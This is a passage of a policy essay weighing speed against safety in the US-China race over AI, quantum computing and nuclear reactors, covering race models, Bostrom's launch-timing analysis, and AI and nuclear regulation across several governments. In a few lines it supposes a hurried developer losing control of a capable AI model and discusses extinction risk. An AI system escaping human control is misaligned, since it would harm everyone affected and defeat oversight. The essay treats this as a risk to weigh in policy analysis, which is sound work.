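The gap in new chips is much wider. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and Chinese factories make little of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The national totals are closer because Chinese companies also use Western chips, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training for a few years, partly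 because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

The US government could itself narrow the gap with China by allowing chip exports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Trump has said he would allow sales of this chip, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the race is too close for safety rules.

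The United States and China are probably close in quantum computing, though secret programs could be ahead of anything public. Google announced a chip with 105 qubits in December 2024, and a Chinese team published results from its own 105-qubit chip three months later. China has also built the largest quantum communication network.

China is well ahead in nuclear construction. Its government approved at least ten reactors each year from 2022 to 2025, and Chinese companies usually finish a reactor in five to seven years, compared with about ten years at Vogtle. Trump's goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 would match about one year of Chinese approvals. If both countries continue as they are, China will probably pass the American total of 94 reactors in the early 2030s.

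### What a lead is worth

The first two premises are hard to reconcile for AI. American companies have led in chatbots since 2022, but Chinese companies are only months behind, so arriving first has not yet given anyone a lasting advantage. Supporters of speed can reply that once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking.

That is plausible, but computing capacity would then matter more than a few months' head start. Parrack argues that a country with more capacity can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so the United States could slow down now and still move faster later. One objection he considers is that China might pool its capacity while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies split a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times the capacity of a pooled Chinese project.

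A lead in quantum code-breaking lasts only until other people replace their encryption, though traffic recorded before then remains vulnerable. A reactor sale ties the buyer to the seller for longer, because the buyer often needs the seller's fuel, parts and advice for decades. But other sellers can still win contracts, as South Korea did in the United Arab Emirates and the Czech Republic despite Russia's long dominance of reactor exports.

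American safety rules do slow American AI companies more than Chinese ones, which don't have to follow them, but how much depends on the rule. Reporting incidents or admitting an auditor requires staff but doesn't take months. A 30-day review delays the release of a finished model, but the company can work on the next one in the meantime, so the delays need not add up. Rules that make developers guard their model weights would protect the American lead, since a rival that steals a model catches up at once.

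Quantum computing has almost no safety rules to remove. Nuclear rules raise American construction costs, but China builds reactors quickly partly because of steady orders and state finance. Foreign regulators often rely on the NRC's reviews when they license an American design, so weaker reviews could lose American companies sales.

The last premise depends on what could go wrong with each technology. If a hurried American company lost control of a very capable AI model, the company's nationality would not reduce the harm. Hurrying makes sense only if it adds very little risk or if a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as losing control. The premise is stronger for quantum computing, because a rival that could read American secrets would do real damage and building a quantum computer quickly endangers hardly anyone. It is weakest for nuclear power, because reactors in China do Americans little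 harm, while an accident at a hastily approved American plant could stop reactor construction in the United States for years.

### The cost of waiting

Another argument for speed would hold even if an agreement with China ended the race. Each year of delay is another year without the benefits, such as new medicines from AI, cleaner air from reactors, or better materials from quantum simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this case for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them.

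A simple rule combines both arguments. Delaying for a year pays if

fall in probability of harm × size of the loss > benefits forgone + rise in the chance that a rival arrives first × cost of that.

The table applies the rule to three decisions. The numbers are invented for illustration, except for some of the nuclear ones, which follow from published estimates.

| | AI: all US companies wait a year before building stronger models | Quantum: US companies wait a year | Nuclear: one reactor gets an extra year of review |
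|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability of harm | 1 percentage point | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Loss if it happens | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| **Harm prevented** | **$1,000 billion** | **$10 billion** | **$0.2 billion** |
| Benefits forgone | $300 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Added cost of a rival arriving first | 5 points × $5 trillion = $250 billion | 10 points × $200 billion = $20 billion | None |
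| **Cost of delay** | **$550 billion** | **$22 billion** | **$0.5 billion** |
| Does delay pay? | Yes | No | No |

For AI, whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the probability of harm. A year's delay must lower the risk by at least 0.55 percentage points to be worthwhile, and nobody knows whether the true figure is 0.1 or 5. That figure depends on what people do with the year. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI. A year's delay would be worth far more if these institutions caught up than if companies simply waited.

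For quantum computing, the case against delay depends on the $20 billion cost of a rival arriving first, shown in the rival row. Without it, delay would cost only $2 billion, less than the harm it would prevent. Replacing the encryption that quantum computers could break reduces both the cost of a rival arriving first and the harm that delay could prevent.

Whether extra review justifies delaying a nuclear reactor depends on the chance of an accident and how much of that risk the review removes. At the median American estimate of one core damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor has a 0.3 percent chance of such an accident over 60 years. The table assumes that the extra review removes a third of this risk and, pessimistically, that every such accident costs about as much as Fukushima. If the actual American accident record is a better guide, the chance is 1.8 percent, and removing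 a third of it prevents $1.2 billion of expected harm, more than the delay would cost. A review that only repeats earlier work removes none of the risk, so it does not justify any delay.

### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, examines how competition itself creates risk. In the model, *n* teams compete to build a transformative AI first. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety helps a team catch up. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

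A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme form of the fourth premise of the race argument. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

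If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*) whenever that is below 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | μ (importance of skill) | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
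| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, adding teams usually raises the risk, while lower enmity and a greater role for skill reduce it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take chances. But the model has only one round and one winner, and teams can't watch each other, respond or agree to slow down. Those possibilities matter most in the argument about China.

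### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, which leaves out rivals, the technology makes output grow faster in every sector that uses it. But a disaster may reveal harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted the technology by then won't be able to give it up.

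In their example, people start with a 20 percent belief that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without one slightly lowers that belief, to about 8 percent after 20 years. Half of the sectors using the technology when the disaster happens cannot stop using it, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and expand slowly at first, then faster. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

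In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman conclude, counterintuitively, that a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less compared with a very rich future. The abstract of the published version limits this result to cases where the damage is large.

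In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. But people in the model learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people can learn only by using it, very slow adoption would delay the learning. The model therefore gives stronger support for trying AI in schools before air traffic control than for a 40-year timetable.

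### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. In its first model, consumption grows by 10 percent for each year people use AI, but each year also brings a small chance that everyone dies. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so another year of AI is worthwhile. At a 2 percent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, and society should stop using AI immediately.

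Even if the annual risk of extinction is only 1 percent, society should eventually stop using the AI, because richer people have more to lose. The timing depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, Jones finds that people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead has an upper limit, under a common assumption (a risk aversion, γ, of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

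His second model has a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Value of extra consumption falls | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

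In the lower two rows, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 percent growth, because people can enjoy only so much wealth. The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk much more. A promise of economic leadership is therefore a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction, and a credible promise of medical progress is a better one. Jones admits that his annual risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". His models also leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer.

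### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

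Waiting is usually better than launching at once if the risk is high and safety research is making progress. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year while people keep dying at the ordinary rate. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save no more life expectancy than that year's deaths would take away. The table gives results calculated from his formula.

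| Risk falls each year by | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

In the middle row, the best choice in this model is to launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone, because so many people would otherwise die while waiting. That result should make anyone uneasy. When safety work is slow, the acceptable risk is even higher. Bostrom's later versions also discount the future and include risk aversion, which mostly lengthens the wait without changing the pattern.

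Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good once a very capable system exists. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with safety work, so he expects rapid progress for a few months. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This plan still requires some control, because somebody must be able to hold back a finished system while rivals catch up. He thinks a leader has limited ability to do this alone, since leads last only a few months.

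A badly designed pause could also backfire. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause again later. Development could move to less careful countries or secret military programs. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI systems could suddenly become much more capable when it ends. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

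Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's conclusion depends on unusual assumptions he should have stated up front. Bostrom answered that they were in the title, which mentions "existing people". That is true, but his conclusion still depends on them. Extinction would also prevent future generations from living, and anyone who counts those lives will accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk.

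### When rivals can respond

Two newer models, in which companies can watch each other, are less gloomy than the 2013 race model. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two companies develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. Going further earns more but raises the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They do so in every equilibrium when they trust each other too little, because each fears that the other will never stop.

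In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can also slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leading company's technology gets ahead of that research. Of the two strategies, racing and pacing, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

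Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year when they race, and safety advances half as fast as the companies do. If they slow down to keep level with safety, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster. Both therefore do better by pacing if racing carries more than a 5 percent annual chance of disaster. Society should slow down at a lower risk than that, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits.

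Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a company that cheats gets further ahead before anyone notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can respond to each other's moves. The newer assumption, that companies can respond, fits AI better because companies release models every few months, and it favors sharing information about unreleased models.

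### What the arguments leave out

A government that believes it is in a race can help to start one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper replies that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a government can't treat its rival's choice as fixed. In the delay rule, a decision to hurry could therefore increase the chance that a rival arrives first, even though it was meant to reduce that chance.

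Some experimental evidence supports them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind whose accumulated risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Their choices reflected early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about governments, but the same fear appears in public debate. The Chinese experts Qi quotes think that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. If Chinese officials agree, they will see an American proposal to slow down together as a trick.

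Hurrying also makes it harder for companies and officials to see the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. It adds that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. This is a reason for rules that bind all developers, since one careful company can't prevent a disaster at another.

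Any rule that multiplies probabilities by losses handles permanent harm poorly. It leaves out the value of being able to launch later, which a country keeps if it waits a year but loses if it causes a catastrophe. Averaging also ignores who bears the loss. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of people, although many would consider extinction worse. When he gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90 percent. Few people would accept that gamble, which is a good reason to distrust the averaging. But delay also causes permanent harm, because people die while waiting for a cure.

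The most serious weakness of these models is that nobody has measured the inputs that determine their results. Jones's answer changes from 40 years of AI to none when the annual risk goes from 1 to 2 percent, and no test can tell those risks apart. Bostrom's answer depends on how much safer each year of research makes AI, which has no agreed measure. Acemoglu and Lensman say their own parameter values are hugely uncertain. An official can get almost any answer from such models by choosing the inputs, so anyone who uses one to defend a policy should have to publish the input value that would reverse the conclusion.

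## How governments combine speed with risk controls

Governments impose risk controls, which make harm less likely or limit the damage, and then look for ways to make those controls faster. They seldom choose outright between speed and delay, because nobody can yet measure how much risk a year's delay would remove. Risk controls can act at four points.

| When it acts | Reactors | AI | Main weakness |
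|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Construction permit | Isolating a model from the internet before training starts | Officials know least about the hazard |
| Before release | Operating license | Tests or registration before launch | Tests may not resemble real use |
| During use | Inspections, shutdown orders | Monitoring, withdrawal of a model | Some harm may come first, and nobody can withdraw published weights |
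| After harm | Compensation from the owner | Lawsuits and fines | The company may be unable to pay |

Liability, the duty to compensate victims, doesn't delay companies and lets them choose their own safeguards. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that it works badly when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes or the victims can't prove who caused it. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent an expected $100 million of damage a year, ten times its price. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it saves money by not buying the safeguard.

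Japanese law made TEPCO liable for nuclear damage without limit, but the claims after Fukushima were more than it could pay, so the government had to finance them.

### Devices that save time

A fast track that only moves some applicants up the queue keeps the review as thorough as before but makes other applicants wait longer. A fast track is riskier when the regulator accepts weaker evidence now in return for better evidence later. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on those terms in 2011. In 2019 a follow-up trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

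A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The British government plans AI sandboxes for sectors where existing rules slow innovation, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the government's aim of "rapid but controlled testing", followed by a swift rollout of reforms. Officials can learn from a trial before they write permanent rules, but a small trial is likely to miss rare harms, so the danger lies in the swift rollout. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 5,000 users has about a 5 percent chance of revealing any cases.

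Putting an expiry date on a rule or permission lets a government act quickly on limited evidence, because a mistake will lapse unless somebody renews it. In April 2025, President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other energy regulators to put expiry dates on many of their rules. However, a busy agency may let a good rule lapse, or renew every rule without reviewing it.

Governments use thresholds to exempt small projects from review. The EU puts extra duties on AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ training operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

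A regulator that accepts another body's tests instead of repeating them also accepts any faults in those tests. In 2013 South Korea's nuclear regulator learned that safety certificates for control cables had been forged. It shut two reactors and kept a third from restarting until the operator replaced the cables.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on loans and assisting in surgery. Companies that make these systems must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, though many can certify their own compliance. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Those whose models exceed a computing threshold must test them for severe risks,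 protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
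| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus delayed some rules but also added a ban. Legislators also shortened the Commission's proposed delay for marking AI-generated content, which would have given companies until February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

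The European Union justified the delays for high-risk systems by saying that technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. It would have been unfair to fine companies for not meeting requirements that nobody had spelled out. Legislators also wrote that the changes would not reduce protection, but that is true of the final rules at most, because someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 won't have the protection originally promised for August 2026.

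An exemption for systems already on the market could last much longer than the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the system safer. Most AI products change too often for this to work for long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

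Some of the cuts are permanent. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a "safety component", a classification that would make it high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people or property. This would normally exempt software that shortens the wait for a lift, but not software that stops the doors from closing on someone. Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. More firms, including some with up to 749 employees, now qualify for simpler paperwork.

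The omnibus also relies on other laws and other certifiers. The Commission can waive particular AI Act duties where a product law gives at least equal protection. Machinery will fall almost entirely under its own law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by August 2028. If the Commission is as late as the standards bodies were, neither set of rules might cover AI in machinery for a while. Organizations that already certify other products may also assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but only for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the product rules apply, so it mainly helps companies that seek approval early.

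Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is right about a company selling hiring software, which will face much the same duties 16 months later, but machinery makers got more than extra time.

Oversight of the largest companies became stronger. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and receives reports of serious incidents, as Orrick notes. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but developers don't need approval before releasing one.

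In the EU, makers of hiring software can certify their own products, but reactor owners need prior approval in the form of a licence from a national regulator. EU law requires these regulators to be separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

### Britain

Britain has an expert testing body for AI but no general AI law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it isn't a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily and don't have to act on its findings. The committee lists ten gaps, including no power to halt a model, no mandatory incident reports and no proper protection for whistleblowers. It wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a British law could set conditions for selling their models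 in Britain but could do little about how they train them.

The government's legislative program of May 2026 included no AI bill, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026). It did include a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out Fingleton's recommendations, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The government was thus using parliamentary time to speed up a regulator that already had strong powers, while frontier AI still had no such regulator.

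The government's tone on AI has since changed. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. An international deal makes sense for a country that hosts few of the developers, but Burnham would be asking other governments for commitments that British law doesn't yet contain.

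Britain is trying to speed up nuclear licensing. Since March 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation has been the single contact for developers whose projects involve several regulators. This saves time without removing any test, though a lead regulator could dismiss a specialist's objection. The UK government is also keeping the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk. It wants to replace long safety cases, which consultants write to satisfy the regulator, with shorter ones that plant operators understand. A shorter case could make a weak argument easier to spot, but it could also hide one if the regulator stops asking for the underlying calculations.

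The UK nuclear regulator says its new guidance on safety cases doesn't compromise standards, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste in England, warned that it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government has assumed the benefits of nuclear deregulation, played down the safety risks, and never compared reactors with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect that part of the motive is to sustain the industry that builds nuclear submarines. Comparing reactors with the alternatives would help decide whether Britain should build them at all, but it wouldn't show that any particular safety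 rule is worth keeping.

### China, South Korea and Japan

China requires approval before release for many AI services. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator to offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Under a national standard, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

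These tests mostly cover content, including political content the government dislikes, so passing them is little evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company uses only for research or internal work, so they would not have covered most of what went wrong at American companies in 2026. Registration can coexist with the "AI Plus" push for adoption because officials can quickly approve a harmless, obedient chatbot.

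China likewise licenses reactors at each stage and wants many more of them. After Fukushima it stopped approving new ones for about a year and a half, and it has since kept new plants on the coast. Its approach to the two technologies is the most consistent of the five governments'. But the state owns the reactor builders and the safety regulator is part of a ministry, so outsiders can't easily tell how free the regulator is to refuse approval.

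South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces. For "high-impact" uses, such as medical care, hiring and the operation of nuclear facilities, they must also manage risks and provide human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size is trivial for a large developer, whereas a Korean reactor owner can lose years of operation. The Kori 2 reactor shut down in April 2023 when its license expired, and the regulator did not approve further operation until November 2025.

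Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote AI in a country that has been slow to use it. It has no fines or bans of its own, although privacy, copyright and criminal law still apply. The government expects companies to cooperate with its policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice. Japan is stricter about nuclear power. The regulator it created after Fukushima can keep a finished reactor shut. In November 2024 it rejected the restart of Tsuruga 2, its first such refusal, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor.

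| Government | AI before public release | AI after release | Recent change in nuclear oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No approval for general-purpose models | Fines; power to withdraw models | Mostly left to member states |
| Britain | Voluntary tests | No special power over frontier models | Faster reviews, same legal dose limits |
| China | Assessment and registration of many services | Suspension of services | Rapid approvals, on the coast only |
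| South Korea | Duties, but no license | Small fines, postponed | Reviews for longer operating lives |
| Japan | No approval | Investigation and advice | Strict restart tests, but longer operating lives |

All five governments require a license for a reactor, regardless of how they regulate AI. The United States does too, but its review of new AI models is voluntary, although one bill described by Hashim and colleagues would require approval. How a country regulates one technology is therefore a poor guide to how it regulates the other. Much of the difference exists because the public has seen reactors melt down. Some of it probably exists because Japan and South Korea are trying to catch up in AI. Neither reason depends on comparing the actual risks of the two technologies.

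### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

This tendency has exceptions in both directions. Doctors warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, when it was new, but the United States didn't fully ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Governments moved much faster on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Although these had been in use for about half a century, governments agreed to limit them in 1987, partly because industry could develop substitutes.

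Most of the knowledge about conventional reactors is now available, but a flaw in a finished plant may be expensive to fix, and the plant may have decades left to run. New designs pose the opposite problem, since they are cheapest to change on paper, before anyone has operating experience. Factory production makes this worse if a company ships dozens of identical reactors before the first has run for long. Starting with a few would delay some of the savings but limit how many reactors share a flaw.

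Quantum computing presents nearly the opposite problem. Governments have known that quantum computers could break widely used encryption since Shor published his method, decades before anyone could build a machine to run it. But that encryption is hard to replace because it is built into devices and software everywhere, and the federal deadlines for replacing it in the most sensitive systems are still years away.

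Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, while customers are already building the model into their work. Acting early can mean regulating the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member governments had to add one, as the European Parliament recounts. Once a model's weights are public, it is too late for most controls.

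Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to reverse. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For AI, his advice favors offering access to a model on the developer's own computers for some months before publishing the weights. For encryption, it favors software that lets users switch encryption methods without rebuilding the whole system. The drawbacks are that researchers who need the weights must wait and flexible software is harder to build. The advice also can't help when a single mistake would do so much harm that there would be no chance to correct it.

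### What the public prefers

*Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026) cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans chose AI safety rules over speed. The Pew Research Center has asked about regulation differently, and the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes have surveyed people in Britain. Gallup and Pew have also asked about nuclear power.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
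|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Is the bigger worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 2024–25 | 3,513 UK residents | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |
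| Gallup, 2025 | About 1,000 US adults | Do you favor or oppose nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity? | 61% favor, 35% oppose |
| Pew, 2025 | About 5,000 US adults | Do you favor or oppose more nuclear power plants? | 59% favor |

Gallup's AI question is the most useful because it includes a trade-off, although a vague one. People might answer differently if the trade-off were a five-year delay to a new cancer drug. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about their bank details rather than a dangerous model. And Gallup asked about keeping rules at a time when the federal government had almost none for frontier AI. Still, a 71-point gap is too large for the wording alone to explain, and Pew's result is in the same direction.

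Support for testing AI models before release crosses party lines. Urwin reports a 2026 Morning Consult poll in which 47 percent of Republican voters strongly supported Trump's plan for such tests and 5 percent strongly opposed it. More than 70 percent wanted mandatory tests by an independent party, which goes further than his order. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, more than 80 percent of Americans supported the plan. The institute campaigns for binding federal AI standards, so its result deserves a little more caution.

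American support for nuclear power has risen a great deal from 44 percent in Gallup's 2016 poll and 43 percent in Pew's 2020 poll. But neither question mentions safety rules. Someone can want more reactors because the NRC is strict, and could change their mind if it became less so. The polls give a government good reason to build reactors, but they aren't evidence that voters want weaker radiation rules or fewer inspections.
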